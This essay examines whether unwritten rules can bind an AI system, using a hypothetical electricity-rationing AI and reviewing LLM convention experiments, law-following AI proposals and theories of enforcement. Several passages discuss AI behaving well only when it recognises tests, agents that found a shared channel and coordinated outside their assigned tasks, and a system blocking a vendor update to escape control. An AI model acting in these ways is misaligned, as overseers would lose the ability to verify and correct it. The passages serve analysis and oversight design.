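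*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that a community could make such rules without first settling whether the system is conscious. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer for practical reasons and can divide up as they like. Its example is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused if the owner is out of reach, even though the ship cannot have agreed to this. The same approach would require an AI system to have a stable identity, so that people could find it and impose consequences on it.

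The operators could accept a rule on the system's behalf if the five governments gave them that role, much as directors act for a company. Without that appointment, a declaration by the operators commits only the operators, who would have to make sure the system gives notice. The operators' commitment might be enough for a hospital. The vendor would be less suitable to speak for the system, since it could accept the rule and later remove it in an update.

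Beyond public acts, Hart's standard requires someone to use the rule to criticise conduct and to regard that criticism as justified. Nobody can do this on the system's behalf, so to meet the standard it would have to treat a blacked-out hospital as a fault in its own allocation of electricity, object when an operator blacked one out, and take a justified complaint as a reason to act differently. Hart did not think that accepting a rule requires feeling compelled by it, so a system without feelings could in principle qualify. But it would need to respond to reasons, and people disagree about whether any AI system does.

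However, as Hart allowed, not everyone in a group has to accept its rules. If the operators and governments use the hospital rule to criticise the system's conduct, and would suspend the system for breaking it, the rule can apply to the system whether or not it accepts the rule. The system's acceptance still matters because it affects whether a hospital can rely on the rule when nobody is checking.

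### Experiments with shared names

Some researchers have tested whether language models develop unwritten rules among themselves. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had copies of a model play a naming game, usually in populations of 24. In each turn, two randomly chosen copies each picked a name from a list of ten single letters. Each gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five turns, but the instructions did not mention a wider population.

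The populations still agreed on a single letter. With three of the four models (Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), they did so within about 15 rounds, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement. Some letters won more often than chance would predict, even with models that showed no preference on the first turn. In games with only two letters, this bias appeared by the third turn because copies responded unevenly to their different histories, so tests of a single copy would have missed it.

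The researchers then took populations that had already agreed on a letter and added committed copies, which always gave the rival letter. The share needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3, or about one copy in a population of 48, to 67 percent with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned one of the letters without any committed copies. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

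In a follow-up, *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used four other models, all small and openly available, and measured how hard it was to move a population between each pair of eight names. For large populations, they calculated the thresholds with a mathematical model and checked it against simulations. The threshold depended heavily on the direction of the change. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed 3 percent could replace one name with another, but reversing the change took more than 63 percent.

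Some changes that were impossible directly became possible in two steps. No committed group of any size could move the DeepSeek population from one particular name to another, but a group could do it by establishing a third name first. Fewer than 10 percent of the two-step routes required less total commitment than the direct one. Even so, one failed challenge doesn't show that a convention is stable. If AI agents for the five operators had to agree on a notice period, a few stubborn agents might fail to move the others directly from 24 hours to 6, but succeed by moving them to 12 first.

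Flint and colleagues also mention agents outside the laboratory that were supposed to work in isolation. These agents found a shared channel, developed conventions within hours, and within days agreed on a course of action outside their assigned tasks. AI systems can evidently develop shared practices that nobody planned.

But agreeing on a name shows that players can coordinate, not that they feel bound by a duty. In the naming game, no player ever gains by choosing a different letter from its partner, so the game cannot show whether a player would keep to a rule when it could gain by breaking it. An operator would face that choice if it could keep its own factories running by cutting off a neighbour's hospital.

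The players also never criticised one another. The game deducted points for a mismatch, and after one, copies of Llama 3.1 switched letters on the next turn about 97 percent of the time, as someone might after a wrong guess. The instructions in the 2025 experiment asked the model to predict a player's next choice from past turns, which put it in the position of Hart's outside observer, who only predicts what others will do. When a committed minority got the group to adopt a new letter, the old one stopped being a good prediction, but nobody had broken a rule.

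### Telling rules from habits

A system has to find unwritten rules before it can respect them. Researchers call the ability to find and follow a community's rules normative competence. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with 48 rules that they expected to be absent from the models' training data, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble".

Two AI agents that knew the rule discussed difficult exam questions with a newcomer that didn't know it, a small model called Gemma 3. If the newcomer's message followed the rule, the other agents shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. If the message broke the rule, they replied only "No response." The newcomer therefore had a reason to learn the rule, but the other agents never explained it.

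Newcomers that had only a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even with a much stronger model. Results improved when the researchers added a component used only to work out the community's rule and edit the newcomer's messages to fit. They tried several designs. One imitated examples of accepted messages, another compared accepted messages with rejected ones, and a third tried to infer what the other agents believed. Each did well on some kinds of rule and badly on others.

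The more revealing test gave individual agents harmless habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer usually copied these along with the rule, and the models that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. In one case the real rule was to include a certain symbol, but the component's written summary listed that symbol, a second symbol and two irrelevant words as requirements.

The researchers then gave copying a drawback. They limited messages to 200 words and gave the agents habits such as writing a sonnet before each answer. A newcomer that understood the difference between the rule and the habit would have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule. Instead, rule-following and accuracy fell in nearly every version, and both fell by more than half with the strongest model, Gemma 4. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with young children, who copy pointless actions less when copying has a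 drawback. No people took this test, though, and a reply of "No response." would leave many human newcomers guessing too.

The same weakness could affect a new model that learned to ration electricity from the records of 2,000 shortages. The records would show that the old system spared hospitals, gave 24 hours' notice and listed districts alphabetically. The operators would complain if the model broke either of the first two practices but would not care if it changed the order of the list. If the model copied all three without distinguishing the rules from the habit, the problem might not show until a severe shortage forced it to choose among them.

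How the model stored what it had learned would also matter. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, such as statutes, which people can state and deliberately change, from implicit norms, such as how close to stand in conversation, which people pick up by watching what others do and punish, and which nobody can state precisely. An unwritten rule need not be implicit in this sense, since anyone can state that monarchs assent to bills. In their computer model of behaviour, an agent retrieves explicit norms from memory and reasons about them, while implicit norms become part of its neural network and work automatically.

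A hospital exemption could exist in an AI system either as a line of instructions that the system consults or as a tendency that training has built into the model. The instruction is easier for operators to find and check, but also easier for someone to delete. Among people, implicit norms are usually stable because nobody can change everyone's habits at once. An AI system's trained tendencies lack that protection, since the vendor can retrain the model at any time.

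Neither form shows whether the exemption is a rule or only a regularity. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) offers three markers for telling them apart, developed for phrases that spread from AI output into human writing. A phrase has become a norm when people correct departures from it, when they expect one another to use it, and when it enters templates or style guides. If teachers adopt an AI system's wording for essay feedback, that wording is a norm once they mark students down for using other words, even if nobody remembers that a machine produced it.

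By these markers, the 24-hour notice could become a rule, even though the system invented it, if operators protested at shorter notice and put the period in their manuals, and districts planned around the full day. Correction, here the operators' protest, is the best of the three markers, because people can expect a merely convenient practice to continue, and can put it in a manual, without thinking they are owed it. All three markers concern what people do, and Liapis and Panagopoulos give the machine's output no authority of its own. The markers can therefore help show that a rule applies to the system, but not that the system accepts it.

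### Law-following AI and Claude's constitution

Developers and lawyers have also tried to instil acceptance by writing down what an AI system should respect. In the most developed legal proposal, *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require that they be designed to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They think holding the people in charge liable is not enough there, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state.

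Earlier proposals of this kind usually involved translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues instead rely on current models' ability to read statutes and judgments in ordinary language. They also want agents to have "a strong motivation to obey the law", which is closer to Hart's idea of acceptance than fear of penalties would be.

The proposal has to create the duties before an agent can follow them. O'Keefe (2025) explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that today's law imposes duties on persons, so telling an AI system to follow the law is a bit like telling a cow to follow it. Existing duties may also fit AI agents badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on a person's intent, which doesn't carry over simply to AI. It adds that acts that are harmless when people do them may cause damage when AI systems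 do them at superhuman speed or on a much larger scale.

A duty to follow the law could cover custom, although an AI agent would find a customary rule harder to establish than a statute. Later work has moved towards international law, but *Treaty-Following AI*, by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi (listed in the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, 2026), concerns treaties, which are written.

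Conventions are a bigger problem for an AI system that rejects only illegal orders, because breaking a convention can be lawful. If King Charles decided to refuse assent to a bill, an AI secretary of this kind would draft the letter for him, since the refusal would be lawful. Similarly, if the hospital exemption is only a convention, a law-following grid system could drop it on a minister's instruction.

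Anthropic took a broader approach in *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour it wants its AI model Claude to have. The company generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and it explains the rules it does impose so that Claude can understand the reasons and ideally agree. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the document directly in training, including to create training data and to rank Claude's answers.

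This approach can extend to rules nobody wrote. Anthropic compares Claude to experienced professionals trusted to use their judgement, and such people usually respect workplace customs without written instructions. A grid system with similar training might keep the hospitals supplied because it recognised what a power cut would do to the patients. It might be less reliable about the 24-hour notice, because it could not work out that number from moral judgement alone. To treat the 24 hours as binding, the system would have to notice that the districts and operators rely on them and would object to shorter notice. That requires the normative competence that the models in Wynn and colleagues' experiment lacked.

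The constitution is also limited to Anthropic's general-access models. It acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it, and a model built to ration electricity could be one of them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) objects that models for the American military are another exception, although ethical limits matter most there. When the Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude in February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Abiri notes that the limits Anthropic relied on were in a contract, not in the constitution.

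Abiri's deeper objection is that Anthropic alone decides what Claude should value, and publishing the decision does not give it democratic authority. In 2023 the company invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI constitution, and only about half of the resulting document overlapped with Anthropic's own version. Frazier (2026) adds in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* that AI companies draft and enforce these documents without outside oversight and have adopted no formal procedure for resolving conflicts between values.

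These criticisms apply especially to unwritten rules, whose authority comes from the people who practise them. If the five countries' practice requires 24 hours' notice, a vendor can use its document to instruct the system to respect that practice, but it is not entitled to shorten the notice to 12 hours. A system that accepted only the vendor's document as authoritative would be deferring to the vendor on a rule whose authority comes from the five countries.

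### Conduct when nobody is checking

It is hard to tell whether any of these methods has produced acceptance. Training does not in itself rule it out, since people also learn most rules from their upbringing. But a company that trains a model to accept a rule will probably also train it to say that it does, so the statement is weak evidence. Knowledge of the text also proves little, since a student can recite a school's rules and still break them. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values before Anthropic had released it. Anthropic confirmed that the description was part of the model's training.

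Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour may differ from the constitution and promises to be open about the differences. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, raises the related concern that training may reward simulated compliance instead of real compliance. Both problems are worse if a system can recognise tests, because it can then follow a rule when it expects someone to check and ignore the rule otherwise.

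A test is weaker evidence if the system can recognise it. Suppose a grid system that accepts the hospital rule spares the hospital in 95 percent of difficult cases, whether or not it thinks someone is watching. A strategic system also does so in 95 percent of cases when it thinks someone is watching, but in only 20 percent otherwise. If the system cannot recognise the test, a system that accepts the rule is 4.75 times as likely to spare the hospital as a strategic one (0.95/0.20). If it can, both are equally likely to spare the hospital, and the result does not help tell them apart.

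If the strategic system recognises 90 percent of tests, it will spare the hospital in 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5 percent of them, so each success raises the odds of acceptance by a factor of only about 1.09. It would take 19 such successes to match the evidence from one success on a test it could not recognise, and even that assumes that it recognises each test independently. If the 19 tests resemble one another, a system that recognises the first will probably recognise the rest.

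Unplanned events can be better evidence than tests. Suppose a storm cuts off the auditors' data for three weeks, but the hospitals' own meters, which the system has never had access to, record whether they lost power. If hospitals lost power more often in those weeks than in comparable shortages when the auditors had data, the system was probably behaving strategically. If they did not, strategy is less likely, but the hospitals' exemption may just be fixed in the program. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that machines that work properly are not merely law-abiding but "embodiments of law". A system that cannot cut off a hospital embodies the hospital rule in this sense, without having to accept it.

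To distinguish an accepted rule from both alternatives, one has to look at several kinds of event:

| Event | Fixed program | Strategy | Accepted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors stop checking for a month | Still spares hospitals | Cuts them off when that pays | Still spares hospitals |
| The five governments agree that 12 hours' notice is enough | Gives 24 hours until someone changes the program | Gives whatever notice the auditors check for | Stops treating 24 hours as owed |
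| An operator overrides the system and blacks out a hospital | Does nothing | Reports it if reporting pays | Objects even if that has a cost |

The first two events are most informative together. Someone who follows an unwritten rule because it is the community's rule should change their behaviour when the community changes the rule, but not when the auditors leave. A strategic system would respond to the auditors' leaving, and a fixed program would respond to neither event. The 12 failures could provide similar evidence. A system that reported them before anyone asked, described them as breaches and took more care in similar cases afterwards would be doing some of what Hart expected of a person who accepts a rule.

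A designer could still program all these responses in advance, so the best test is a case the designer did not foresee, such as a patient who depends on a ventilator at home. A system that had only learned a list of hospital addresses would treat the house like any other. One that understood the rule's purpose might ask the operators whether the exemption should cover the patient, and give a reason.

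Safety concerns limit this kind of evidence. A person's willingness to defy orders can be strong evidence that they accept a rule. But a grid system that blocked a vendor's update to protect the hospitals would have escaped human control, and Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight even when it is confident it is right. The system could show its acceptance by objecting to the update publicly and then letting the operators install it. An official who objects may lose a promotion or a job, which makes the objection more credible. The system's objection could carry the same weight only if the system had something comparable to lose.

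## Enforcement when no court can act

The hospitals in the grid example would be safer if whoever controls the system had something to lose by cutting them off. Often no court has the power to impose a penalty for that. Governments still follow most unwritten rules most of the time, and lawyers and political scientists have tried to work out what a government would lose by breaking one.

### Dicey's route from convention to law

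Some of Dicey's contemporaries thought that politicians obeyed conventions for fear of impeachment, a trial before Parliament. Dicey replied that nobody had been impeached for violating the constitution in more than 150 years, and that a minister who feared impeachment would advise the crown not to summon Parliament. Others credited public opinion. Dicey thought this only restated the puzzle, because the public also condemns murder, and people still commit it despite the police and the courts.

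His own answer was that a government that broke the fundamental conventions would soon have to break the law as well. By convention, Parliament meets at least once a year. Dicey imagined a government that did not summon it for two years, and traced what would follow:

1. The act that allowed officers to discipline soldiers lasted only a year, so it would expire.
2. The government would have to disband the army or keep it without legal authority. If it kept the army, everyone who helped to control it would risk prosecution.
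3. Some taxes also needed yearly renewal, so a large part of the revenue would no longer be legally due, and taxpayers could sue the collectors who demanded it.
4. The government could not lawfully spend the money that still came in.
5. To carry on, it would need the help of hundreds of people, including the governors of the Bank of England, and it could not protect any of them from the courts.

In Dicey's phrase, the law "legalises passive resistance". It punishes the official who obeys an illegal order, and it protects the one who refuses.

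The House of Commons could use the same dependence against a government that had lost its confidence and would not resign, by rejecting the next army act or the act that authorised spending. No Parliament had gone that far, but Dicey thought the threat was enough, just as most people pay their debts without a visit from the sheriff. The threat needed the voters' support, however. In the winter of 1783–84 William Pitt stayed in office despite repeated defeats in the Commons. His opponents, led by Charles James Fox, threatened to use these powers but gave up when they saw that the country favoured Pitt, who then won the election.

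Dragu and Polborn use game theory to analyse the officials in Dicey's last step. In their model, a ruler prefers an illegal policy but needs administrators to carry it out. If the administrators could be punished once the ruler loses power, they delay, and the ruler may do better with a legal policy that they implement properly. But the administrators have a coordination problem, so the same legal limits can hold or fail depending on what each administrator expects the others to do.

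### Conventions that politicians can break lawfully

Jennings objected that politicians can break many conventions without coming into conflict with the law. A minister who misleads Parliament and refuses to resign commits no offence by staying in office. If King Charles refused assent to an ordinary bill, no tax would expire and no officer would lose authority over his soldiers.

Breaking a convention sometimes even causes legal trouble for those who respected it. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected the government's budget, against the convention that it leaves taxation to the Commons. The Lords broke no law, but the government lost its legal authority to collect that year's income tax.

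A reviewer for The Spectator (1938) found another reason for doubt in a later book by Jennings. The book discussed the Statute of Westminster, the 1931 act that gave Britain's dominions legislative independence, and asked whether Parliament could permanently give up its sovereignty. Jennings expected the courts to say it could not. If he was right, a British act that broke a commitment to a dominion would still have been valid in British courts, and people in London could have carried it out without breaking the law. The reviewer thought the question itself made Dicey's conclusion less important.

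Dicey conceded that politicians often break individual conventions. He claimed the force of law mainly for the principle behind them, which is that governments must follow the will of the Commons and ultimately of the nation. His theory therefore explains why no British government can rule for long without Parliament, but not why new governments follow the convention of leaving their predecessors' files unread.

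Dicey's theory would work for the hospital rule only if cutting off a hospital soon left the system's controllers without authority they needed, and if the people they relied on could refuse to continue without that authority. Neither condition holds in the grid example, because nobody ever gave the system authority that could expire.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, bases a theory of limited government on what citizens expect of one another, much as a colonel finds it easier to refuse an illegal order if he expects other colonels to refuse too. In the model, a ruler can violate the rights of some citizens and will lose power only if enough citizens resist together. Those who resist alone suffer for it and achieve nothing. Citizens also differ in their interests and in their views of what the ruler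 owes them, so agreement rarely arises on its own. The limits hold when citizens agree on what counts as a breach and expect one another to react to it. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing because respecting them is then in the ruler's own interest.

England's revolution of 1688 fits the model. The Tories supported the crown while it acted against their Whig rivals, but then James II began to threaten Tory interests as well. Leaders of both parties backed William of Orange, and the Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed the royal acts they would no longer tolerate.

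A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much a country's decision to resist a breach depends on what it expects other countries to do. Suppose an update makes the grid system favour data centres over hospitals. If nobody challenges this breach, each of the five countries loses 3 points. A country can refuse to cooperate by rationing electricity by hand, but it loses 1 point by doing so. The vendor withdraws the update only if all five refuse.

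Let *p* be a government's estimate of the chance that the other four will all refuse. If the government goes along with the update, the breach stands and the government loses 3. If it refuses, it loses 1 for certain and another 3 unless the other four also refuse, so its expected loss is 1 + 3(1 − *p*). Refusing has the smaller expected loss when 1 + 3(1 − *p*) < 3, or *p* > 1/3.

This is difficult because four other governments must also refuse. If each is independently 70 percent likely to refuse, *p* is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. The government therefore goes along, the others reason the same way, and refusal fails. At 80 percent, *p* is about 0.41, so every government refuses and the vendor gives in. The threshold is about 76 percent. In both cases, all five governments would do better by refusing together, because each would lose 1 instead of 3.

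If the operators have come to depend on the system, they lose more by refusing. Suppose each loses 2.5, because few of its engineers can still ration by hand. Now *p* must exceed 2.5/3, or 0.83, and each of the others must be about 96 percent likely to refuse. The five would still gain a little by refusing together, but a small doubt about one neighbour is enough to stop them from refusing.

If fewer countries were needed to reverse the breach, there would be a different problem, because each government would rather leave refusing to the others, and perhaps too few would refuse. Suppose any three refusals are enough, and every country benefits from the reversal. A government's own refusal then matters only if exactly two of the other four refuse. If each of those four is 80 percent likely to refuse, the chance of that is about 15 percent, too small to justify giving up 1 to avoid a loss of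 3.

The calculations also assume that the governments decide independently, but a clear rule can make them more likely to decide alike. If all five have agreed in advance that taking power from a hospital to supply a data centre is a breach, and all can read the published reasons, whatever persuades one government will probably persuade the rest. A government that is ready to refuse can then count on the others. The 24-hour notice would work well for the same reason, because anyone can check whether the deadline was met. A vague duty to ration fairly would leave the five governments arguing about whether a breach had happened.

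Even a clear rule may fail if the system wrongs one country at a time. Suppose the update causes one country a loss of 15 and the other four no loss, so that the total harm is the same as before. The four have no immediate reason to accept a loss of 1 each to enforce the rule. Even if a government were sure that all the others would join in, it should do so only if it thought that tolerating the breach would raise its own chance of losing 15 later by more than about 7 percentage points. This gives whoever controls the system a reason to concentrate the harm on a country that the others regard as a special case, such as the one that objected in the first year.

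### Why a ruler might want to be punishable

In Weingast's model, subjects impose limits on a ruler. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explains why a ruler might help them do it. A leader needs supporters to win power, and they fight for him because they expect a reward. Once he has won, he is tempted to withhold it, and supporters who foresee this will not fight for him.

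If the leader deals with each supporter separately and cheats one of them, only that one stops fighting for him, because the others never hear about it. Myerson proves that such a leader would always do better with more supporters than he can credibly promise to keep. He can gain their trust by bringing them together in a court, where they learn how he treats each of them. If one complains, all of them stop trusting him, and he has no one to fight for him against his next challenger.

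Myerson's formulas show how much a ruler with such a court can credibly promise. Suppose a ruler takes in 100 a year, discounts future income at 5 percent a year, faces a challenger every five years on average, and wins half his battles if he has loyal supporters. If he stops paying them, he keeps the full 100 a year until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 100/(0.05 + 0.2), or 400. If he pays them a total of *W* a year, his position is worth (100 − *W*)/(0.05 + 0.2 − 0.1). That is at least 400 as long as *W* is no more than 40, so he can credibly promise them up to 40 percent of his revenue.

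If challengers arrive only every 20 years, the figure falls to 25 percent. If they never arrive, he cannot credibly promise anything, because he no longer needs anyone to fight for him.

The ruler's court protects only the people he needs. Myerson says the essential agreement is between a leader and his active supporters, and the general population is not a party to it. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, adds that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state, and with it the means to challenge him. A council of courtiers without soldiers or money would therefore not restrain him.

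The vendor of the grid system has a similar problem before its first sale. Operators will hesitate to hand over their work if they expect the vendor to raise prices or change the rules once they can no longer manage without it. The vendor could reassure them by letting all five operators compare complaints and suspend payment together. This might be good business, but households that lose power would benefit only if the operators took up their complaints.

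*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, applies the same reasoning to AI companies. Like Abiri and Frazier, it objects that Anthropic alone controls Claude's constitution, and it compares the company to Frederick the Great, whose enlightened policies depended on his staying alive. As a first step, it proposes a board of five to seven outsiders that could delay any deployment by 90 days. It also suggests that accepting such checks may help a company earn more trust and attract better researchers.

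The essay's historical model is England's public debt. Before 1688 the crown often changed or broke the terms of its loans, so credit was expensive. Afterwards, major changes needed Parliament's assent. The underlying study is by Douglass North and Barry Weingast. Its main point, as summarised in PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, is that a rule has different effects when the sovereign can easily revise it than when nobody can.

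However, the crown accepted limits while it still needed to borrow. A vendor has much more reason to accept them before its customers depend on it than afterwards. *The Enlightened Absolutists* argues that, for AI in general, the checks must exist before the capability does.

### Reciprocity, countermeasures and reputation

States that break customary law rarely face a judge, but they usually have to deal with the same neighbours again, and even Goldsmith and Posner accepted that this can restrain them. For example, a government that arrests a foreign ambassador puts its own diplomats abroad at risk.

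International law also lets an injured state take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to pressure a wrongdoer to comply. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state must normally first call on the other state to comply. Its response must be proportionate and must end when the other state complies. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights.

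A dispute between the United States and France in 1978 shows how this works. Pan Am, an American airline, wanted to fly passengers from the West Coast to Paris with a change to a smaller aircraft in London. France stopped the flights. The United States believed an aviation agreement allowed them, so it prepared to bar Air France from Los Angeles. The two governments soon agreed to arbitration. The tribunal accepted the American reading of the agreement and found that the planned ban was not clearly disproportionate.

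If one of the five countries used the grid system to take power from a neighbour's hospital, the neighbour might withhold a payment it owed under an electricity treaty. It could not black out a hospital in return, because the patients' right to life does not depend on how their government behaves. Countermeasures would also be of little use against the system itself, because it is not a state. If a vendor's update harmed all five countries equally, there might be no state to take countermeasures against.

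The vendor would still have a reputation to protect, because buyers in other countries may hear that it broke an accepted rule and choose another vendor. But reputation restrains a vendor only if buyers can learn what happened and have an alternative. A reputation also tends to be specific to one kind of conduct, for companies as for states. A government may default on its bonds and still respect embassies, and a vendor known for reliable service may lose few customers by shortening the notice period from 24 hours to 20.

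### What an AI governor depends on

Dicey's argument works because governments needed things only Parliament could renew, and Myerson's works because rulers needed people to fight for them. An unwritten rule could bind an AI governor in the same way if the governor, or whoever controls it, needed something that others could withhold.

| What the system needs | Who could withhold it | What would weaken the threat |
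|---|---|---|
| Electricity for its data centre | The operator that supplies the site | Backup generators, or copies of the system in several countries |
| New chips | Manufacturers, and governments that control exports | Spare stocks, since installed chips run for years |
| Officials who carry out its decisions | Engineers in the control rooms | Switches that obey the system directly |
| Renewed legal authority | Governments and regulators | Renewal as a formality, or equipment that works without it |

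These dependencies differ in how precisely people can use them. Cutting off the data centre's electricity stops the system at once, but stops the good allocations along with the bad. Withholding chips may have no effect for years. An engineer can refuse to cut off one hospital but still carry out the rest of the list.

That kind of refusal is also the easiest to lose. Suppose cutting power to a hospital requires 40 engineers, any one of whom can stop it by refusing, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 percent. If remote switching reduces the 40 engineers to two, the chance falls to about 10 percent. If no engineers are needed, the chance is zero, even though the law and the hospital rule have not changed.

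*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to whole societies. It claims that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him, so he cannot treat them, or the people they come from, too badly.

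AI could remove governments' need for people as taxpayers, enforcers and officials. If machines did most of the work, taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace police and soldiers who might refuse an order, and AI systems could draft and apply laws. Nobody would have to plan this, since countries and companies that kept people in these roles would fall behind those that did not. Elections might continue while votes gradually lost their effect.

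Kulveit and colleagues also expect the usual remedies to create new dependence. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, it gains economic power over them just as they lose economic power over it. They suggest mandatory human oversight, and taxes on AI revenue that would pay for human participation, but they regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps. The more such limits cost, the stronger the incentive to evade them. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

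Their main historical evidence is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or other external income and can therefore listen less to its citizens. This is suggestive, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that already work can evidently survive a windfall. Norway is not a full test, because its state still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work.

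The argument also depends on how far AI progresses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they combine gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped short of replacing everyone, the remaining people could become more powerful, at least for a time. Two irreplaceable engineers may have more influence than 40 who are easy to replace, though two are also easier to bribe or threaten.

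AI systems that refuse illegal orders, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, could make up for some of the lost human refusals. But unlike 40 engineers, 40 copies of one model would probably all refuse or all comply, and whoever could retrain the model could change all their answers at once.

The argument is already plausible for the grid on a small scale, because each operator saves money by cutting its control-room staff. If only one country kept its 40 engineers, its consumers would pay more for electricity than their neighbours. The five countries could avoid this by agreeing that each will keep enough people to refuse an order and to ration electricity by hand. Such an agreement is far easier among five countries that share a network than among all the world's governments.

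### Authority that lapses

Dicey's example of the army act suggests that the five governments could deliberately keep the grid system somewhat dependent on them by having its mandate expire every two years unless they voted to renew it.

This would remove much of the coordination problem in the example. A country that refuses alone loses 1, or 2.5 if it has become dependent, and gains nothing. A country that votes against renewal and is outvoted loses nothing extra, provided nobody punishes it for its vote. If its side wins, it takes the loss from doing without the system but avoids the loss of 3. It should therefore vote against renewal whenever the loss from doing without the system is less than 3, however little it trusts the others.

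A motion to suspend the system would have the same advantage, but somebody would have to propose it, and the system would stay in charge if the vote were deadlocked. With expiring authority, the vote is held on a fixed date and a deadlock ends the mandate. If renewal needed all five votes, one government could withhold its vote to get cheap electricity for its smelters, so a majority of three is probably safer.

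Renewal can easily become automatic. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it, so the person who uses the powers also decides whether to renew them. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. In Britain, Parliament now passes a new armed forces act every five years and votes to continue it in the years between, and has not let the army's legal basis lapse in more than two centuries.

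Dicey would say that a long run of renewals doesn't prove that the power to refuse has gone, since a government that expects a real vote will behave well enough to win it. This is a fair reply for the British army, which gives Parliament little reason to refuse. Refusals do happen elsewhere. In March 2020, several American surveillance powers expired because Congress and the president could not agree on the terms for extending them. The intelligence agencies had other powers they could use, which made the lapse easier to tolerate.

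The grid operators might have no other way to ration electricity. If each country would lose 4 in a lapse, even a government that hates the update will vote to keep the system and lose 3. Expiry helps governments act together, but to manage without the AI system they also need a simpler method of rationing. Britain's emergency plan for severe shortages, for example, sorts consumers into lettered blocks that lose power in turn for about three hours, with exemptions for some protected sites. Such a rota would waste more electricity than the AI system's allocations, but ordinary engineers could run it. If it reduced each country's loss in a lapse from 4 to 1.5, a threat not to renew would be credible again.

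Authority would also be easier to withhold if it expired in May, when demand is usually low, rather than in January. The operators could use the rota for a week before each vote so that the governments knew what a refusal would involve. That week would have its own risks, and ministers would be tempted to cancel it after a few uneventful years.

A legal lapse would also achieve little if the switches still accepted the system's commands. Dicey's government was helpless because soldiers and tax collectors could refuse to act without authority, which a remote switch cannot do. The five countries could make the switches accept only commands with a digital certificate that expires unless officials from three countries renew it, so that the lapse also cut off the system's control. Websites already use certificates that expire within months, but many renew them with software that nobody watches.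 To prevent automatic renewal, the grid officials would have to sign in person, with a key that neither the vendor nor the system could use.

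## Enforcement by courts and by writing the rule down

An expiring certificate would stop the grid system only when officials refused to renew it. A hospital on tomorrow's list of cuts needs help sooner, and its lawyers would probably go to a judge. Courts in several countries have done more with conventions than the traditional view allows. On that view, the judge can do nothing if the hospital exemption is only a convention.

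### What judges do with conventions

In *Judging Constitutional Conventions*, Ahmed, Albert and Perry distinguish three things a court may do with a convention. It recognises a convention when it establishes, as a matter of fact, that the convention exists and what it covers. It uses a convention when that finding helps it answer a legal question, such as what a statute means. It enforces a convention when it responds to an actual or threatened breach by preventing it or holding someone to account for it.

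In *Attorney General v Jonathan Cape*, reported in 1976, the court used a convention to help it apply existing law. Richard Crossman, a minister in Britain's Labour governments of the 1960s, had kept a diary of cabinet meetings, and his publisher planned to print it after his death. By convention, ministers keep cabinet discussions secret so that they can argue freely and then defend the result together. The attorney general asked the court to stop publication. The judge, Lord Widgery, applied the law of confidence, which protects secrets shared in trust. He did not treat the convention as a legal rule, but it helped to explain why cabinet discussions were confidential. He refused to stop publication because the meetings were about ten years old and the diary would no longer inhibit ministers.

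The UK Supreme Court was more cautious in the *Miller* case of 2017, about Britain's departure from the European Union. By convention, the UK Parliament does not normally change the powers of the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland without their consent. The devolved governments argued that a statute authorising departure would change those powers. The court accepted that it could take account of a convention when deciding a legal question, but it refused to rule on what this one covered, saying that judges are "neither the parents nor the guardians of political conventions".

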